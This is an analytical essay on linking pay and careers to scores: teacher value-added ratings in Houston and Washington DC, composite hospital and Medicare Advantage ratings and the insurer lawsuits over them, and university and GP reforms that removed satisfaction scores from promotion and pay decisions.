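Houston's school district attached severe consequences to teachers' value-added scores. It bought the scores from the software company SAS, whose model compared the growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average. The district divided each score by its standard error, a measure of how much the score might vary by chance, and rated a teacher "well below" average if the result was under −2.

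Dividing this way makes the score depend on the number of pupils as well as the size of the shortfall. In the formula above, a teacher whose pupils fall 0.1 standard deviations short gets −1 if she has 25 pupils and about −2.4 if she has 150. Even if the model is right, about 23 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers will fall below −2 by chance in a given year.

In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, and judged principals partly on whether it met that goal. In each school year from 2011–12 to 2013–14, between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective left, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

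The teachers' union sued. SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets, so neither teachers nor the district could check a score. Even an expert witness with much more access than any teacher couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, because changing one score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's.

The judge rejected the union's argument that value added was too flawed to use, because the Constitution lets governments rely on crude tools. He also rejected its claims of vagueness and unequal treatment. But he let the case proceed on the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair hearing, because teachers can't contest scores they can't check. According to the AFT, the union's national organisation, the district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores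 they couldn't independently test. Unions brought more than a dozen such lawsuits around that time (Education Week, 2017).

Publishing the formula would have answered much of the judge's objection. Value-added scores would still be harder to check than student ratings, which a lecturer can average herself, because each score depends on the results of thousands of other teachers' pupils.

The union also alleged that the district made supervisors match their classroom observation scores to teachers' value-added scores. The district denied this, and the judge did not resolve the dispute. If the allegation was true, the observations were no longer separate evidence, and a value-added score that was low by chance counted against a teacher twice.

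### Washington's more favourable result

In 2009, Washington DC's public schools introduced IMPACT, which gives each teacher a score from 100 to 400. In its first years, teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs at once, and those who scored between 175 and 249 lost theirs if they didn't reach 250 the following year. Teachers who scored 350 or more could get bonuses of up to $25,000, and those who did so a second time got a permanent raise of up to $27,000.

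Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers just below each cut-off with teachers just above it. A teacher who scored 249 is probably much like one who scored 250, so if their later careers differ, the threat of dismissal is the likely reason. Scoring just below 250 made teachers 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved their scores by 0.27 standard deviations more than teachers just above 250. Teachers just above 350, who could now earn a raise, improved by 0.24 standard deviations more than those just below it.

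The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, found that the working paper didn't meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to check whether the groups were comparable. Dee and colleagues later studied the revised scheme and reported more of these checks. They again found that the threat of dismissal led more weak teachers to leave, but their evidence that the remaining teachers improved was less certain. They also cite research finding that the teachers who replaced low scorers raised pupils' achievement substantially more, which is more persuasive evidence than a rise in the scheme's own score.

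Washington's success is fairly weak evidence about value added, however. Only about 17% of its general teachers had a value-added score, because the rest taught grades or subjects without a suitable test. Observations made up 75% of the other teachers' total scores, and much of the remainder came from pupils' progress towards goals that the teacher had chosen and the principal had approved. Observation scores rose by about the same amount whether the observer was the school's own administrator or an outsider, so lenient principals don't seem to explain the rise.

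The district has since reduced the weight of value added for teachers who have those scores, from 50% to 35% in 2012. DCPS's *IMPACT Review Evolutions to IMPACT* (2022) announced a further cut to 25%, with scores averaged over two years to make them steadier. Teachers had complained of stress. The district also added pupil surveys, according to Education Week (2019), so evaluations now include pupils' approval alongside the measure meant to improve on it. The scheme is still running, with guidebooks for 2026–27.

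The benefits have been uneven. *Differential Responses to Teacher Evaluation Incentives* (2024) found that new Black teachers in Washington faced the most threats of dismissal and had the least to gain from raises, and that they responded to neither incentive.

### Its errors and those of student ratings

Rewarding teachers for test results produces its own Goodhart effect, because teachers can raise scores by spending more time on the topics and question types in the test, without improving understanding as much. The Houston plaintiffs complained that exams like these encouraged memorising over critical thinking, according to Courthouse News.

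Staff can also change students' answers. Newspapers reported allegations of cheating on Washington's tests, though the most prominent predated IMPACT. Outside security firms later found serious violations in no more than a dozen classrooms a year, and leaving those teachers out didn't change Dee and Wyckoff's results. School leaders in the same district also manipulated attendance and course-credit records to meet targets for their schools. Those records didn't count towards teachers' IMPACT scores and didn't have the same outside checks.

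Cheating on a value-added test also lowers the next teacher's score. In the example above, if last year's teacher had added 10 points to every student's score, this year's predictions would rise by 8 and this year's teacher's score would fall from +2 to −6.

| Source of error | Student ratings | Learning gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 25 students | Small: reliability about 0.90 | Larger: about 0.66 at best, on the assumptions above |
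| Prejudice against the teacher | Can lower the score | Little direct effect if outsiders mark the test |
| Generous grading | Probably raises the score | No effect on an outside test |
| Unusual classes | Small and optional classes score higher | Unrecorded advantages count as good teaching |
| What the measure misses | Whatever students can't judge | Whatever the test leaves out |
| Easy ways to game it | Higher grades, pleading | Drilling for the test, altering answers |

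Learning gains are closer than ratings to what a university wants, but they are noisier, so ranking teachers by them takes several years of data. With 25 students a year, three years of data would raise the reliability in the example from 0.66 to about 0.85.

A university with a large course taught in many sections could use learning gains this way at modest cost. Someone other than the section teachers should write and mark the shared exam, and the university should also look at students' results in the next course, which are harder to raise by drilling. If a teacher's students do badly three years in a row, a trained observer should visit her class before anyone decides anything about her job.

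## Combining satisfaction with outcomes in one score

An institution that measures both satisfaction and outcomes still has to decide who gets the bonus when the two disagree. Institutions usually use a composite score, which combines several weighted measures into one number. Supporters also hope it will guard against misleading satisfaction scores, because poor outcomes should offset the high satisfaction score of a hospital that charms its patients but treats them badly. Whether they do depends on how the analyst combines the measures.

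### Building the score

Suppose that 80% of patients at Northside hospital give it a 9 or 10, and 8.5% suffer a serious complication. At Southside the figures are 70% and 7%. The analyst can't simply add these percentages, because a high one is good for satisfaction and bad for complications. One solution is to score each hospital by its position between the worst and best in the country:

points = 100 × (hospital − worst) / (best − worst)

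If satisfaction ranges from 60% at the worst hospital to 85% at the best, and complication rates range from 10% to 5%, Northside gets 80 points for satisfaction and 30 for outcomes, while Southside gets 40 and 60.

| | Northside | Southside | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction counts 25%, outcomes 75% | 42.5 | 55 | Southside |
| Satisfaction counts 50%, outcomes 50% | 55 | 50 | Northside |
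| Same, but hospitals need 40 on outcomes to qualify | excluded | 50 | Southside |

Northside ranks above Southside when satisfaction makes up more than 43% of the combined score. Statistical tests cannot determine whether it should make up that much, because the weight depends on how much approval the institution would accept in exchange for a complication.

The scale can also change the ranking. If a few hospitals with extreme scores widened the satisfaction range to 50–90%, Northside would get 75 points for satisfaction and Southside 50. With equal weights, Southside would then win by 55 to 52.5, although neither hospital had changed.

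Adding the points lets a strong result fully make up for a weak one. A minimum score prevents this, but then a hospital with 39 points on outcomes gets nothing while one with 41 gets full credit, so luck decides some cases. Multiplying the two scores is a compromise. Northside (80 × 30) and Southside (40 × 60) tie at 2,400, and a hospital that scores zero on either measure gets zero overall.

### Weights as exchange rates

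In this example, one percentage point more satisfaction adds 4 points on the common scale, and one percentage point fewer complications adds 20. With equal weights, a hospital therefore gains as much by raising satisfaction 5 percentage points as by cutting complications by 1. If it treats 10,000 patients a year and collects 300 completed surveys, 15 additional favourable replies raise its score as much as sparing 100 patients a complication. Staff would have to win over more than 15 patients to get those replies, because they don't know who will respond. If satisfaction has a weight of 25% and complications 75%, matching the gain from sparing those 100 patients takes 45 additional favourable replies.

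Managers who want a higher score will spend money where it buys the most points. Suppose communication training raises the satisfaction score by one point for every $20,000 spent, and preventing complications raises the outcomes score by one point for every $50,000. If the two scores are weighted equally, raising the combined score by one point costs $40,000 through training and $100,000 through preventing complications, so managers will pay for training. If satisfaction counts for 25%, the same point costs $80,000 through training and about $67,000 through preventing complications, so they will pay to prevent complications.

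If pleading with patients for a 10 raised satisfaction by one point for $5,000, it would cost only $20,000 per composite point even at a weight of 25%. The weight would have to fall below about 9% before preventing complications became the cheaper way to raise the composite. Lowering the weight may therefore discourage honest work on communication long before it discourages pleading.

### Medicare's payments to hospitals

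Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which ties part of hospitals' Medicare payments to HCAHPS scores, gives 25% each to HCAHPS, clinical outcomes such as deaths, safety (mainly infections), and cost. CMS adds the four together, so a low death rate can make up for poor HCAHPS scores, and the reverse. Hospitals earn points either for a high score or for improvement, and extra points for keeping every experience measure above the median, according to Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*. The extra points discourage hospitals from neglecting one part of their patients' experience, but good surveys can still offset poor outcomes.

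Papanicolas and colleagues followed 3,452 hospitals from 2008 to 2014. The share of patients giving a 9 or 10 rose from 64.3% to 70.9%, but most of the increase came before the payment scheme began in 2011. The share rose by 1.49 percentage points a year before the scheme and 0.55 a year after.

A slowdown alone doesn't show that payment failed, since early gains may have been easier. Papanicolas and colleagues therefore compared the 3,033 hospitals in the scheme with 419 outside it. Both groups had improved at similar rates before the scheme, and both slowed afterwards, to 0.56 points a year inside it and 0.47 outside. The difference between the two slowdowns was small enough that it could be due to chance. Patients' willingness to recommend the hospital, which CMS measured but didn't pay for, followed the same pattern.

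The comparison group was imperfect. Most of its hospitals were critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals that CMS pays differently), and the other 40 were in Maryland, which had its own incentives. Matching hospitals by size, region, ownership and teaching status produced the same result.

According to a summary by the AHA, Ryan and colleagues also compared exposed and unexposed hospitals over the scheme's first four years and found no meaningful gain in patients' experience or in clinical processes. Deaths fell among pneumonia patients but not among those with heart attacks or heart failure. Nancy Foster, the association's vice president for quality, argued that hospitals try to do well on any measure Medicare selects, whether or not money depends on it. If so, the unexposed hospitals were responding too, and the comparison understates the scheme's effect. But scores rose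 more slowly, which is the opposite of what a strong response everywhere should have produced.

*Association of the Medicare Value-Based Purchasing Program With Changes in Patient Care* extends the record to 2019 for 2,266 hospitals. The 549 that served the most disadvantaged patients had lower scores throughout. Before 2011 both groups gained 1.84 points a year. Afterwards the gains slowed to 0.49 points a year at the hospitals serving disadvantaged patients and 0.42 at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Because every hospital was in the scheme, the study can't establish whether payment raised scores, but payment didn't close the gap between the two groups.

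The paid hospitals did not improve more than the unpaid ones, which suggests that payment did not lead to widespread pleading for high scores. The incentive was probably too small, at half a percent of base payments split among several topics.

### Halving the weight of members' opinions

Much more money depends on the Star Ratings for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own. CMS rates each contract with an insurer from one to five stars, in half-star steps, and shows the ratings to people choosing a plan. The ratings also affect payments, as Judge Lisa Godbey Wood explains in a 2026 ruling attached to Kimberly's *Rule 28(j) supplemental authority in Humana v. HHS* (2026), a letter from a lawyer in a related case. Insurers bid to cover patients, and if a bid is below a local maximum called the benchmark, CMS gives the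 insurer part of the difference. A rating of four stars or more can raise the benchmark, and higher-rated plans receive a larger share of the difference.

CMS converts a plan's result on each measure into one to five stars, then takes a weighted average of the stars across measures. CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* gives most measures of clinical processes, such as cancer screening, a weight of 1. Controlling blood pressure has a weight of 3, and improvement since the previous year has a weight of 5. The measures of members' experience, complaints and access to services each have a weight of 2, down from 4 in the 2025 ratings.

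CMS had raised that weight to 4 for the 2023 ratings to give members' accounts more influence. In an April 2023 rule, it decided to return the weight to 2, to balance the types of measure better and match its other quality programmes. For a plan scored on all 43 measures in the 2026 list, experience, complaints and access make up 36% of the total weight (28 of 77). At a weight of 4, they would have made up 53% (56 of 105).

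The change can move a plan across the four-star line, which is at an average of 3.75 because CMS rounds to the nearest half star. These two invented plans leave out CMS's smaller adjustments:

| | Experience, complaints and access | Everything else | At weight 4 | At weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular plan, weaker clinical results | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.94, four stars | 3.74, three and a half |
| Less popular plan, stronger clinical results | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.72, three and a half | 3.87, four stars |

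The average rating across all plans with drug coverage rose only from 3.95 stars in the 2025 ratings to 3.98 in the 2026 ratings, according to CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025). Members' ratings of their health plan averaged 3.2 stars in both 2023 and 2025, while the higher weight applied. The higher weight may still have had an effect, because CMS resets the star thresholds every year to fit how plans perform, so all plans could improve without gaining a star.

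An April 2026 rule will remove eleven more measures in the 2028 and 2029 ratings, including complaints, members leaving the plan, customer service and members' rating of their care. PQA's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), a summary by an organisation that develops measures of medication use, sets out CMS's reasons. Plans scored so similarly on many of the measures that small differences decided their stars, and CMS considered others duplicates or better suited to checking compliance. CMS promised to keep publishing the results. Its expert panel had recommended keeping as many measures as possible, so that no single one would sway the rating.

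Removing those measures from the 2026 list would cut the combined weight of the experience, complaints and access measures from 36% of the total to 21%. The number of measures based on members' survey answers about their care and coverage would fall from eight to six, but their share of the total weight would stay at about 21%. The rule mainly removes administrative checks and records of what members did, such as leaving.

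The same rule keeps a bonus for plans whose results are both high and consistent, which gives them some reason not to neglect any one area. CMS had intended to replace it with a reward for good results among disadvantaged members. Insurers will receive more than $18 billion extra over ten years from the changes combined, according to *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* (Parduhn, 2026).

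### Insurers challenge the list

With this much money at stake, insurers have a strong reason to contest measures on which they do badly. Clover, a small insurer, expected about four stars for 2026, received 3.5 and sued. On 27 May 2026, Judge Wood ruled that CMS should not have used 20 of the measures in Clover's rating. According to *Clover Insurance v. HHS* (2026), an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring, she held that ten relied on data the law didn't allow CMS to use, such as prescription records and test calls to call centres. For the other ten, CMS had skipped the formal public consultation that the law requires.

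The 20 measures carried 36 of the 77 units of weight, or 47%. They included seven of the eight survey measures, all but the overall rating of the health plan. The judge's objections concerned the agency's legal authority and procedure, and she didn't find that the surveys measured care badly.

Without the 20 measures, Clover's rating rose to 4.5 stars. The company had said the lower rating would cost it $120 million in bonuses, according to MedCity News' *CMS recalculates star ratings again* (2026). In June, CMS also recalculated other insurers' ratings and let them keep the new rating if it was higher. That barely changed the average, according to Parduhn's *CMS recalculates Medicare Advantage stars after Clover lawsuit loss* (2026).

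But CMS left out a different set of 18 measures for those insurers, according to Elevance Health's *Plaintiffs' Combined Response in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief in the insurer's own lawsuit. Elevance wanted the same 20 removed and calculated that one of its contracts would then average 4.32, which rounds to 4.5 stars. CMS also removed the 20 measures, but it recalculated the thresholds as if it had removed them for every insurer, which gave the contract four stars. Elevance estimated that the difference was worth about $115 million.

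Both calculations are defensible because a plan's stars depend on how every other plan did. An institution that drops a measure for one unit has to decide whether to rescore all the others.

The law remains unsettled. CMS appealed the Clover ruling in July (Halleman, 2026, *CMS appeals Clover MA stars lawsuit*), and a federal judge in Texas had earlier rejected a similar argument about consultation. In August, Judge Wood refused Elevance an emergency recalculation, partly because the company had waited too long, but let its case continue (Becker's, *Federal court denies Elevance's bid for emergency 2026 star ratings recalculation*). In October, Centene sued over its 2027 ratings (Parduhn, 2026, *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*).

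CMS had published those ratings on 8 October. The average was 3.99, down from a revised 4.01 for 2026, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026). The share of contracts with at least four stars fell from 44% to 37%, although the June recalculation had raised the 44% figure. The weight rose from 1 to 3 for two measures that use members' own reports to assess whether their physical and mental health improved or held steady.

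Individual insurers' results moved far more than the average. At Humana, the share of members in plans with at least four stars rose from 41% to 93% in a year, according to Parduhn's *Humana soars, Alignment plummets in 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (2026). Service may have improved, but probably not by that much. Each rating covers a whole contract, so when a large contract's score rises from just below 3.75 to just above it, all its members move into the four-star group.

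### England's teaching awards

England made a similar cut to the weight of student opinion. The Teaching Excellence Framework gives universities Gold, Silver or Bronze awards. For the awards announced in June 2017, six measures counted equally. Three came from the National Student Survey, one recorded whether students stayed on their courses, and two covered what graduates did next. The government then halved the weight of each survey measure, which reduced their combined share from a half to a third. The measures determined only a provisional award, which a panel could change after reading the university's own case. The new weights applied to all participating universities at once, so it is hard to tell whether they affected teaching.

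The Office for Students abandoned the single weighted total in the 2023 round. Universities now receive one rating for student experience, which uses the survey, and another for student outcomes, which uses records of whether students finish their degrees and what they do afterwards. The overall rating can be no more than one grade above the lower of the two, so a university with Gold for experience and Bronze for outcomes can't get more than Silver. Statistics make up no more than half the evidence for either rating, and the rest comes mainly from what the university and its students submit. In 2025 the regulator proposed assessing every university on a rolling cycle.

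### Dilution or discipline?

In all three schemes, combining measures mostly reduced the weight of the satisfaction score. A smaller weight makes each point of approval count for less, whether a hospital earned it by listening to patients or by pleading with them. To discourage gaming, the composite needs a second measure that gets worse when someone games the satisfaction score.

Outcomes can reveal gaming only when it harms patients. If doctors please patients with needless prescriptions, some of the damage may appear in complications or readmissions. But when a nurse begs patients for a 10, their chance of dying doesn't change, so the score won't reveal the begging however much weight it gives to deaths.

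The number of members who leave is a better check on an insurer's survey scores. Suppose a plan coaxes its members into answers that earn it an extra star on the measure of how they rate the plan. That measure has a weight of 2 out of 77, so the plan's average rises by 0.026 stars. If disappointed members then leave and the plan loses a star on the measure of members leaving, which also has a weight of 2, the gain disappears. Under the April 2026 rule, CMS will stop counting departures in the ratings from 2029, though it will still publish the figure.

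An institution building a composite should therefore list the ways people could raise the satisfaction score dishonestly and look for a measure that would expose each one. It should set a minimum standard for outcomes where poor results do serious harm, using several years of data so that one unlucky year doesn't disqualify a good hospital. It should also publish the component scores separately, because a patient choosing between Northside and Southside may want to give complications much more weight than the official score does.

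## Taking scores out of promotion and pay

Giving a satisfaction score less weight in a composite still leaves people some reason to inflate it. Some institutions have gone further by keeping the score out of decisions about careers and pay, or by limiting what decision-makers may conclude from it. Others reward teams for their joint score instead of rewarding individuals.

| Arrangement | Effect on gaming | Main drawback |
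|---|---|---|
| Only the person rated sees the score | Removes most of the motive | Managers may not learn that someone is doing badly |
| Committees may read the score, but not as a measure of quality | Reduces the motive if committees obey the rule | Nobody can check what a committee member concludes privately |
| The score is one source among several | Reduces the motive somewhat | The other evidence may be worse |
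| The employer pays a team for its joint score | One person's pleading earns less | So does one person's good work |

Paying workers by their team's score weakens the incentive to solve customers' problems as much as the incentive to plead for high ratings. Suppose ten call-centre workers each receive 20 survey replies a month. A worker who gets one customer to give a 9 instead of an 8, whether by pleading or by solving the customer's problem, raises her own Net Promoter Score by 5 points but her team's by only half a point. The team's score is steadier because it uses 200 replies instead of 20, but a manager can still tell all ten workers to plead.

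### What the Ryerson arbitrator ordered

The best-known ban on using student ratings to judge teaching came from a labour dispute. Ryerson University in Toronto, now called Toronto Metropolitan University, had discussed the ratings with its faculty union since 2003, and the union filed a formal grievance in 2009, according to Farr (2018), in *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*. In June 2018 the arbitrator, William Kaplan, ruled largely in the union's favour. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) lists what he required:

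- The university must not use the ratings to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure.
- Letters replace numbers on the answer scale, and the question "Overall the faculty member was effective" disappears.
- Reports show how many students chose each answer, along with the response rate.
- The university teaches deans and committee members about the biases in ratings.
- Lecturers without tenure return to paper forms, except in online courses, unless the university and the union agree on a substitute.

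Kaplan accepted evidence that ratings vary with a lecturer's race, gender, accent, age and attractiveness, and with the size and subject of the class, according to a law firm's summary, Goldblatt Partners' *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?* (2018). Two experts from the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the main reports. One of them, the statistician Philip Stark, argues that no formula can remove the bias. Nobody contested the expert evidence, so Kaplan didn't have to choose between Stark's view and that of researchers such as Marsh, who think ratings measure teaching reasonably well.

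He was particularly critical of averages, which he thought were useless for judging teaching effectiveness. Averages can hide large differences. If every student gives one lecturer a 4 out of 5, and three-quarters of another's students give a 5 while the rest give a 1, both lecturers average 4. A committee that sees the full spread will notice that a quarter of the second class was very dissatisfied. But prejudice can affect the spread as much as the average, and committee members can still turn letters back into numbers.

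The ruling left ratings in promotion files. Kaplan let committees use them as evidence of students' experience, but not to draw conclusions about teaching effectiveness. This distinction is hard to apply. The university's guidance said ratings could show whether students got timely feedback, which is clearly about their experience, but also whether assignments and teaching tools had improved their understanding, which is close to what most people mean by effective teaching. The university admitted that it and the union interpreted the ruling differently. StFXAUT's *Student Evaluations* (2018), a bulletin from the faculty union at another Canadian university, also misstated the ruling. It told members that ratings were now one source for judging teaching effectiveness, though not the primary one, when Kaplan had ruled that they shouldn't be used for that at all.

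### What remained at Ryerson by 2026

In autumn 2023 the university cut the survey to five questions, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Faculty/Course Survey*. Kaplan also settled the next collective agreement, in July 2024. That agreement renamed the questionnaire the Course Operations Survey and confirmed that committees would not use it to judge teaching effectiveness, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Toronto Metropolitan Faculty Association (TFA) Collective Agreement* (2024). It expired in June 2026.

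Toronto Metropolitan University's *Course Operations Survey (formerly Faculty/Course Survey)* lists the five questions for early 2026, which cover whether students received timely feedback, whether the course documents told them what they needed to know about how the course was organised, whether the class met on time, whether the instructor was available as promised, and whether students were treated fairly. Most of these are close to questions about students' own experience, which students can answer well. None of them lets students say that the instructor explains things badly.

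Only the lecturer receives the results, which are left out of annual reports. Lecturers seeking tenure or promotion may choose whether to include them, and committees must not hold it against anyone who leaves them out.

That last rule is hard to enforce. If only lecturers with above-average results include them, a committee can guess that a lecturer who leaves them out is below average. The better lecturers among those who left them out then gain by including theirs, and this repeats until only those with the worst results leave them out. The university can forbid a committee to write down this inference but can't stop its members from making it. Its rule for contract lecturers is firmer, since hiring committees shouldn't give extra points to applicants who submit their results.

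One of Kaplan's protections no longer applies in practice, because the university suspended paper forms in early 2020 and normally runs the survey online. This matters less than it would have in 2018 because committees now see the results only if the lecturer wants them to.

### Southern California's quick ban and slower replacement

The University of Southern California acted without a ruling. Inside Higher Ed's *Teaching Eval Shake-Up* (May 2018) reported that the university had stopped using student ratings in tenure and promotion decisions, effective immediately. Research on bias had persuaded the provost, Michael Quick, and he didn't wait for the university to finish designing a system of peer review. Until it was ready, committees would judge teaching mainly by lecturers' own written reflections. These were a weak substitute, because the lecturers writing them had the most at stake.

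The university softened the ban after hearing from its staff. Doerer (2019) reports in *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here's How* that by January 2019 the university had moved to a largely peer-based process, which used ratings only to measure student engagement. Colleagues visit the lecturer's classes and read their course materials and reflections. They must take training about bias before they judge the lecturer's observable behaviour.

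The university also replaced questions on the student questionnaire such as "How would you rate your professor?" with questions about course design and assignments. Students also reported how many hours they had worked outside class and how often they had contacted the professor.

Even under the original ban, the ratings could affect careers indirectly. Lecturers had to explain in their reflections how they had used students' feedback. Schools within the university could also use ratings to find lecturers who needed help or whose behaviour required investigation. This kind of screening is probably the most defensible use of a crude score, since a false alarm leads to a conversation or a classroom visit instead of the loss of a job.

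### Oregon ends the averages

The University of Oregon's reform began with two students, Emily Wu and Kenneth Ancell, who wanted to study the link between ratings and grade inflation. They used records from the university's two largest schools, journalism and business. Doerer reports they found that female teachers received lower ratings although their students tended to achieve more, and that students whose teacher in a prerequisite course had high ratings tended to do worse in the next course. Their professor, the economist Bill Harbaugh, set up a task force in 2017.

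According to SERC's *University of Oregon* (2025), the gender gap was small by the standards of published research but large enough to matter when departments ranked lecturers by their averages. A difference of a tenth of a point can change the order of lecturers whose averages are close.

Oregon's faculty senate proposed that from autumn 2018 committees should stop using numerical ratings in decisions about tenure, promotion and merit pay. Any committee that still used them would have to include a statement explaining why. In the new survey, students choose from a list the aspects of teaching that helped them most and those that could improve, then write comments about them. The university no longer produces averages. It also added a mid-term survey that only the lecturer sees, and a form on which lecturers can describe what they changed and why.

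Oregon compared its old and new surveys for the same instructor teaching the same course. The new survey brought in more written feedback, and the share of comments that were personal fell from 21% to 1.5%. The size of the drop and the like-for-like comparison make this strong evidence that better prompts keep students on the subject, but a student can still be prejudiced while writing politely about course organisation. The university also has a committee that removes discriminatory, obscene or irrelevant comments from lecturers' files.

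The mid-term survey shows how teachers can use feedback that has no consequences for them. Chuck Kalnbach, who teaches management, learned from it that his students had wanted more direction about an exam they had just taken. He had deliberately not given them a study guide because the course was about coping with ambiguity. Doerer reports that he explained this to the class and planned to stress it from the start the next time he taught the course. A lecturer worried about his average score might have promised a study guide for the next exam.

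Without the averages, the quality of the other evidence mattered more. Staff who evaluated their colleagues said that peer reviews varied in form, rarely suggested improvements and were sometimes seen as "love letters". In 2023 the senate passed new policies on peer review, and the university now recommends a standard form that requires specific examples. Departments are still rewriting their own rules to match.

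### What happened to teaching and grades

Ryerson, Southern California and Oregon do not appear to have published evidence on whether students learned more or grades changed after their reforms. Oregon tested its questionnaire, but that does not show whether teaching improved.

Grades would be the easiest outcome to check, because universities already hold the data. About two-thirds of respondents to an American Association of University Professors survey said that ratings put pressure on them to grade generously. If they are right, grades should fall, or at least rise more slowly, when ratings stop affecting careers. But simply comparing grades before and after would be misleading, because the pandemic disrupted grading soon after all three reforms began.

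Oregon's departments are adopting the new rules at different times, so Oregon could compare grades, and students' results in later courses, between departments that changed early and those that haven't yet changed. The comparison would be imperfect, since the departments keenest on better teaching may have moved first, and the averages had already disappeared everywhere. But it would be inexpensive and would provide some evidence where there is now almost none.

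### What committees use instead

When Kaplan's ruling appeared, a reader named Jim Clark raised the most serious objection in the comments under Farr's article. A union representative had said that peer reviews and teaching dossiers (files of evidence lecturers compile about their own teaching) were more reliable than ratings. Clark asked for the evidence and doubted that a few visits by colleagues could match the judgement of students who had attended for a whole term.

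A handful of classroom visits usually gives a less consistent assessment than a full class's questionnaires, and a dossier contains only what its author chose to include. Kaplan conceded that it is "probably impossible to precisely measure teaching effectiveness", but thought this didn't justify relying too heavily on a flawed tool. He praised dossiers and peer review without holding them to the standard that ratings had failed.

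This doesn't make ratings the better basis for promotion, because students can agree and still share a prejudice. Colleagues may share it too, and the university warned its committees to look for bias in peer assessments. A sensible test would compare the errors of the whole file with and without ratings, but nobody seems to have measured these at any of the three universities.

Removing the score also takes influence away from students. Ken Ryalls told Doerer that it was "ludicrous" to think students had nothing to say about teaching. His organisation sells student questionnaires, but his objection is sound. Students can anonymously lower a neglectful lecturer's average. If only the lecturer sees the results, then to alert the institution a student has to make a formal complaint, perhaps about someone who is about to grade her.

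Another reader of Farr's article, a former head of department, said the senior colleagues his university sent to observe younger ones had no idea what to look for. A university that drops ratings before training its reviewers may therefore end up relying on one unprepared professor's opinion instead of those of 40 students.

### How England paid family doctors by survey

English general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) worked under almost every arrangement for linking pay to patient surveys in turn. In 2004 the government tied about a quarter of their pay to a points system called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. It covered mainly clinical care, but practices also earned points for surveying their patients, discussing the results and writing an action plan, whatever scores the patients gave them.

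Of 224 practices in the East Midlands, 201 did the paperwork needed for full marks on patient experience in 2005–06. A separate national survey then asked the practices' patients about access, such as whether they could get an appointment within two days or see the doctor they wanted. Patients of the full-mark practices were more satisfied with opening hours, after adjustment for the kinds of patients and practices involved, but reported no better access on the other four measures.

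In 2007 and 2008 the government tied payments to what patients said about getting appointments, and in 2009 it moved this incentive into the points system. *The GP Patient Survey for use in primary care* (Campbell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) describes the new questionnaire, which had 66 items. Only two of them determined pay: whether patients could get an urgent appointment and whether they could book ahead. £68 million depended on the answers, and an outside survey firm now handled the doctors' scores.

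Many practices received less than they had expected and appealed, arguing that too few patients had replied. Roland, Elliott and colleagues (2009) examined this complaint in *Reliability of patient responses in pay for performance schemes*, using 2.2 million replies from 8,273 practices. The response rate was only 38%, but once they allowed for differences in patients, practices with low response rates were at no systematic disadvantage. The average practice had enough replies for its two scores to have reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.95, higher than those of most student ratings.

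The doctors still had good reason to complain, because the payment formula magnified small errors. Roland and colleagues found that a 2009 change to the formula had increased the effect of chance on payments. In an accompanying editorial, Chris Salisbury calculated that chance alone could give a practice from 15% to 85% of the maximum, according to Research Live's *Study points to pitfalls of linking doctors’ pay with surveys*. The same article gives a margin of error of up to 7 points either way for some practices.

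A simple formula shows how a reliable survey can produce such unreliable pay. Suppose a practice gets nothing if 70% of patients give the favourable answer, the full amount if 90% do, and a proportional share in between:

share of maximum pay = (score − 70) / 20

A practice whose true score is 80% deserves half the money. If chance moves its measured score to 73%, it gets 15% of the money, and if chance moves the score to 87%, it gets 85%. If the same money were spread over 50 points instead of 20, say from 45% to 95%, the practice would get between 56% and 84%. It would also gain less from a real improvement, so a designer who makes payments steadier this way also weakens the incentive.

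### Why England stopped

Ministers ended the link between the survey and GPs' pay in April 2011. The year before, the government had stopped managing GPs' performance on access as part of a wider cut in NHS targets, Iacobucci reported in the doctors' magazine Pulse. The change released 58.5 points per practice, worth about £7,600 to a typical practice at that year's rate of £130.51 a point.

Accounts differ on why this happened. *Dissecting GMS contract changes* (Jaques, 2011) reports that the negotiators dropped these and other indicators essentially because they thought GPs no longer needed to be paid to do these things. *GPAQ-R*, a paper about a later patient questionnaire, attributes the withdrawal partly to the large random variation in payments. Both could be true. The end of the access targets would also have removed the main political reason to keep a scheme that doctors disliked.

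The government then went back to paying for participation. From 2011 practices could earn £1.10 per registered patient by consulting a patient group and running a local survey, whatever the patients said. NHS England (2013) announced that it would also retire the patient-experience indicator still in the points system, worth 33 points, and put most of the money released by that round of cuts to the system into basic funding per patient.

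England kept its national survey after it stopped tying pay to the scores, so patients and researchers could still compare practices. Northern Ireland stopped its GP survey when the pay indicators ended, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Health, and moved questions about GP consultations into a general health survey. An institution that wants to keep the information should find another reason to fund the survey before it removes the bonus.

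Nobody seems to have isolated the withdrawal's effect on patients' access. *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact on the quality of life of adult patients with diabetes?* cites several studies of the rest of the points system, which found that removing payments can lower the recorded quality of care. Care itself may fall less than the records suggest, because doctors who are no longer paid for an activity may still do it without writing it down. Salisbury proposed measuring access by checking electronic appointment systems or having researchers pose as patients, which would show how long people wait without relying on patients' memory or mood.

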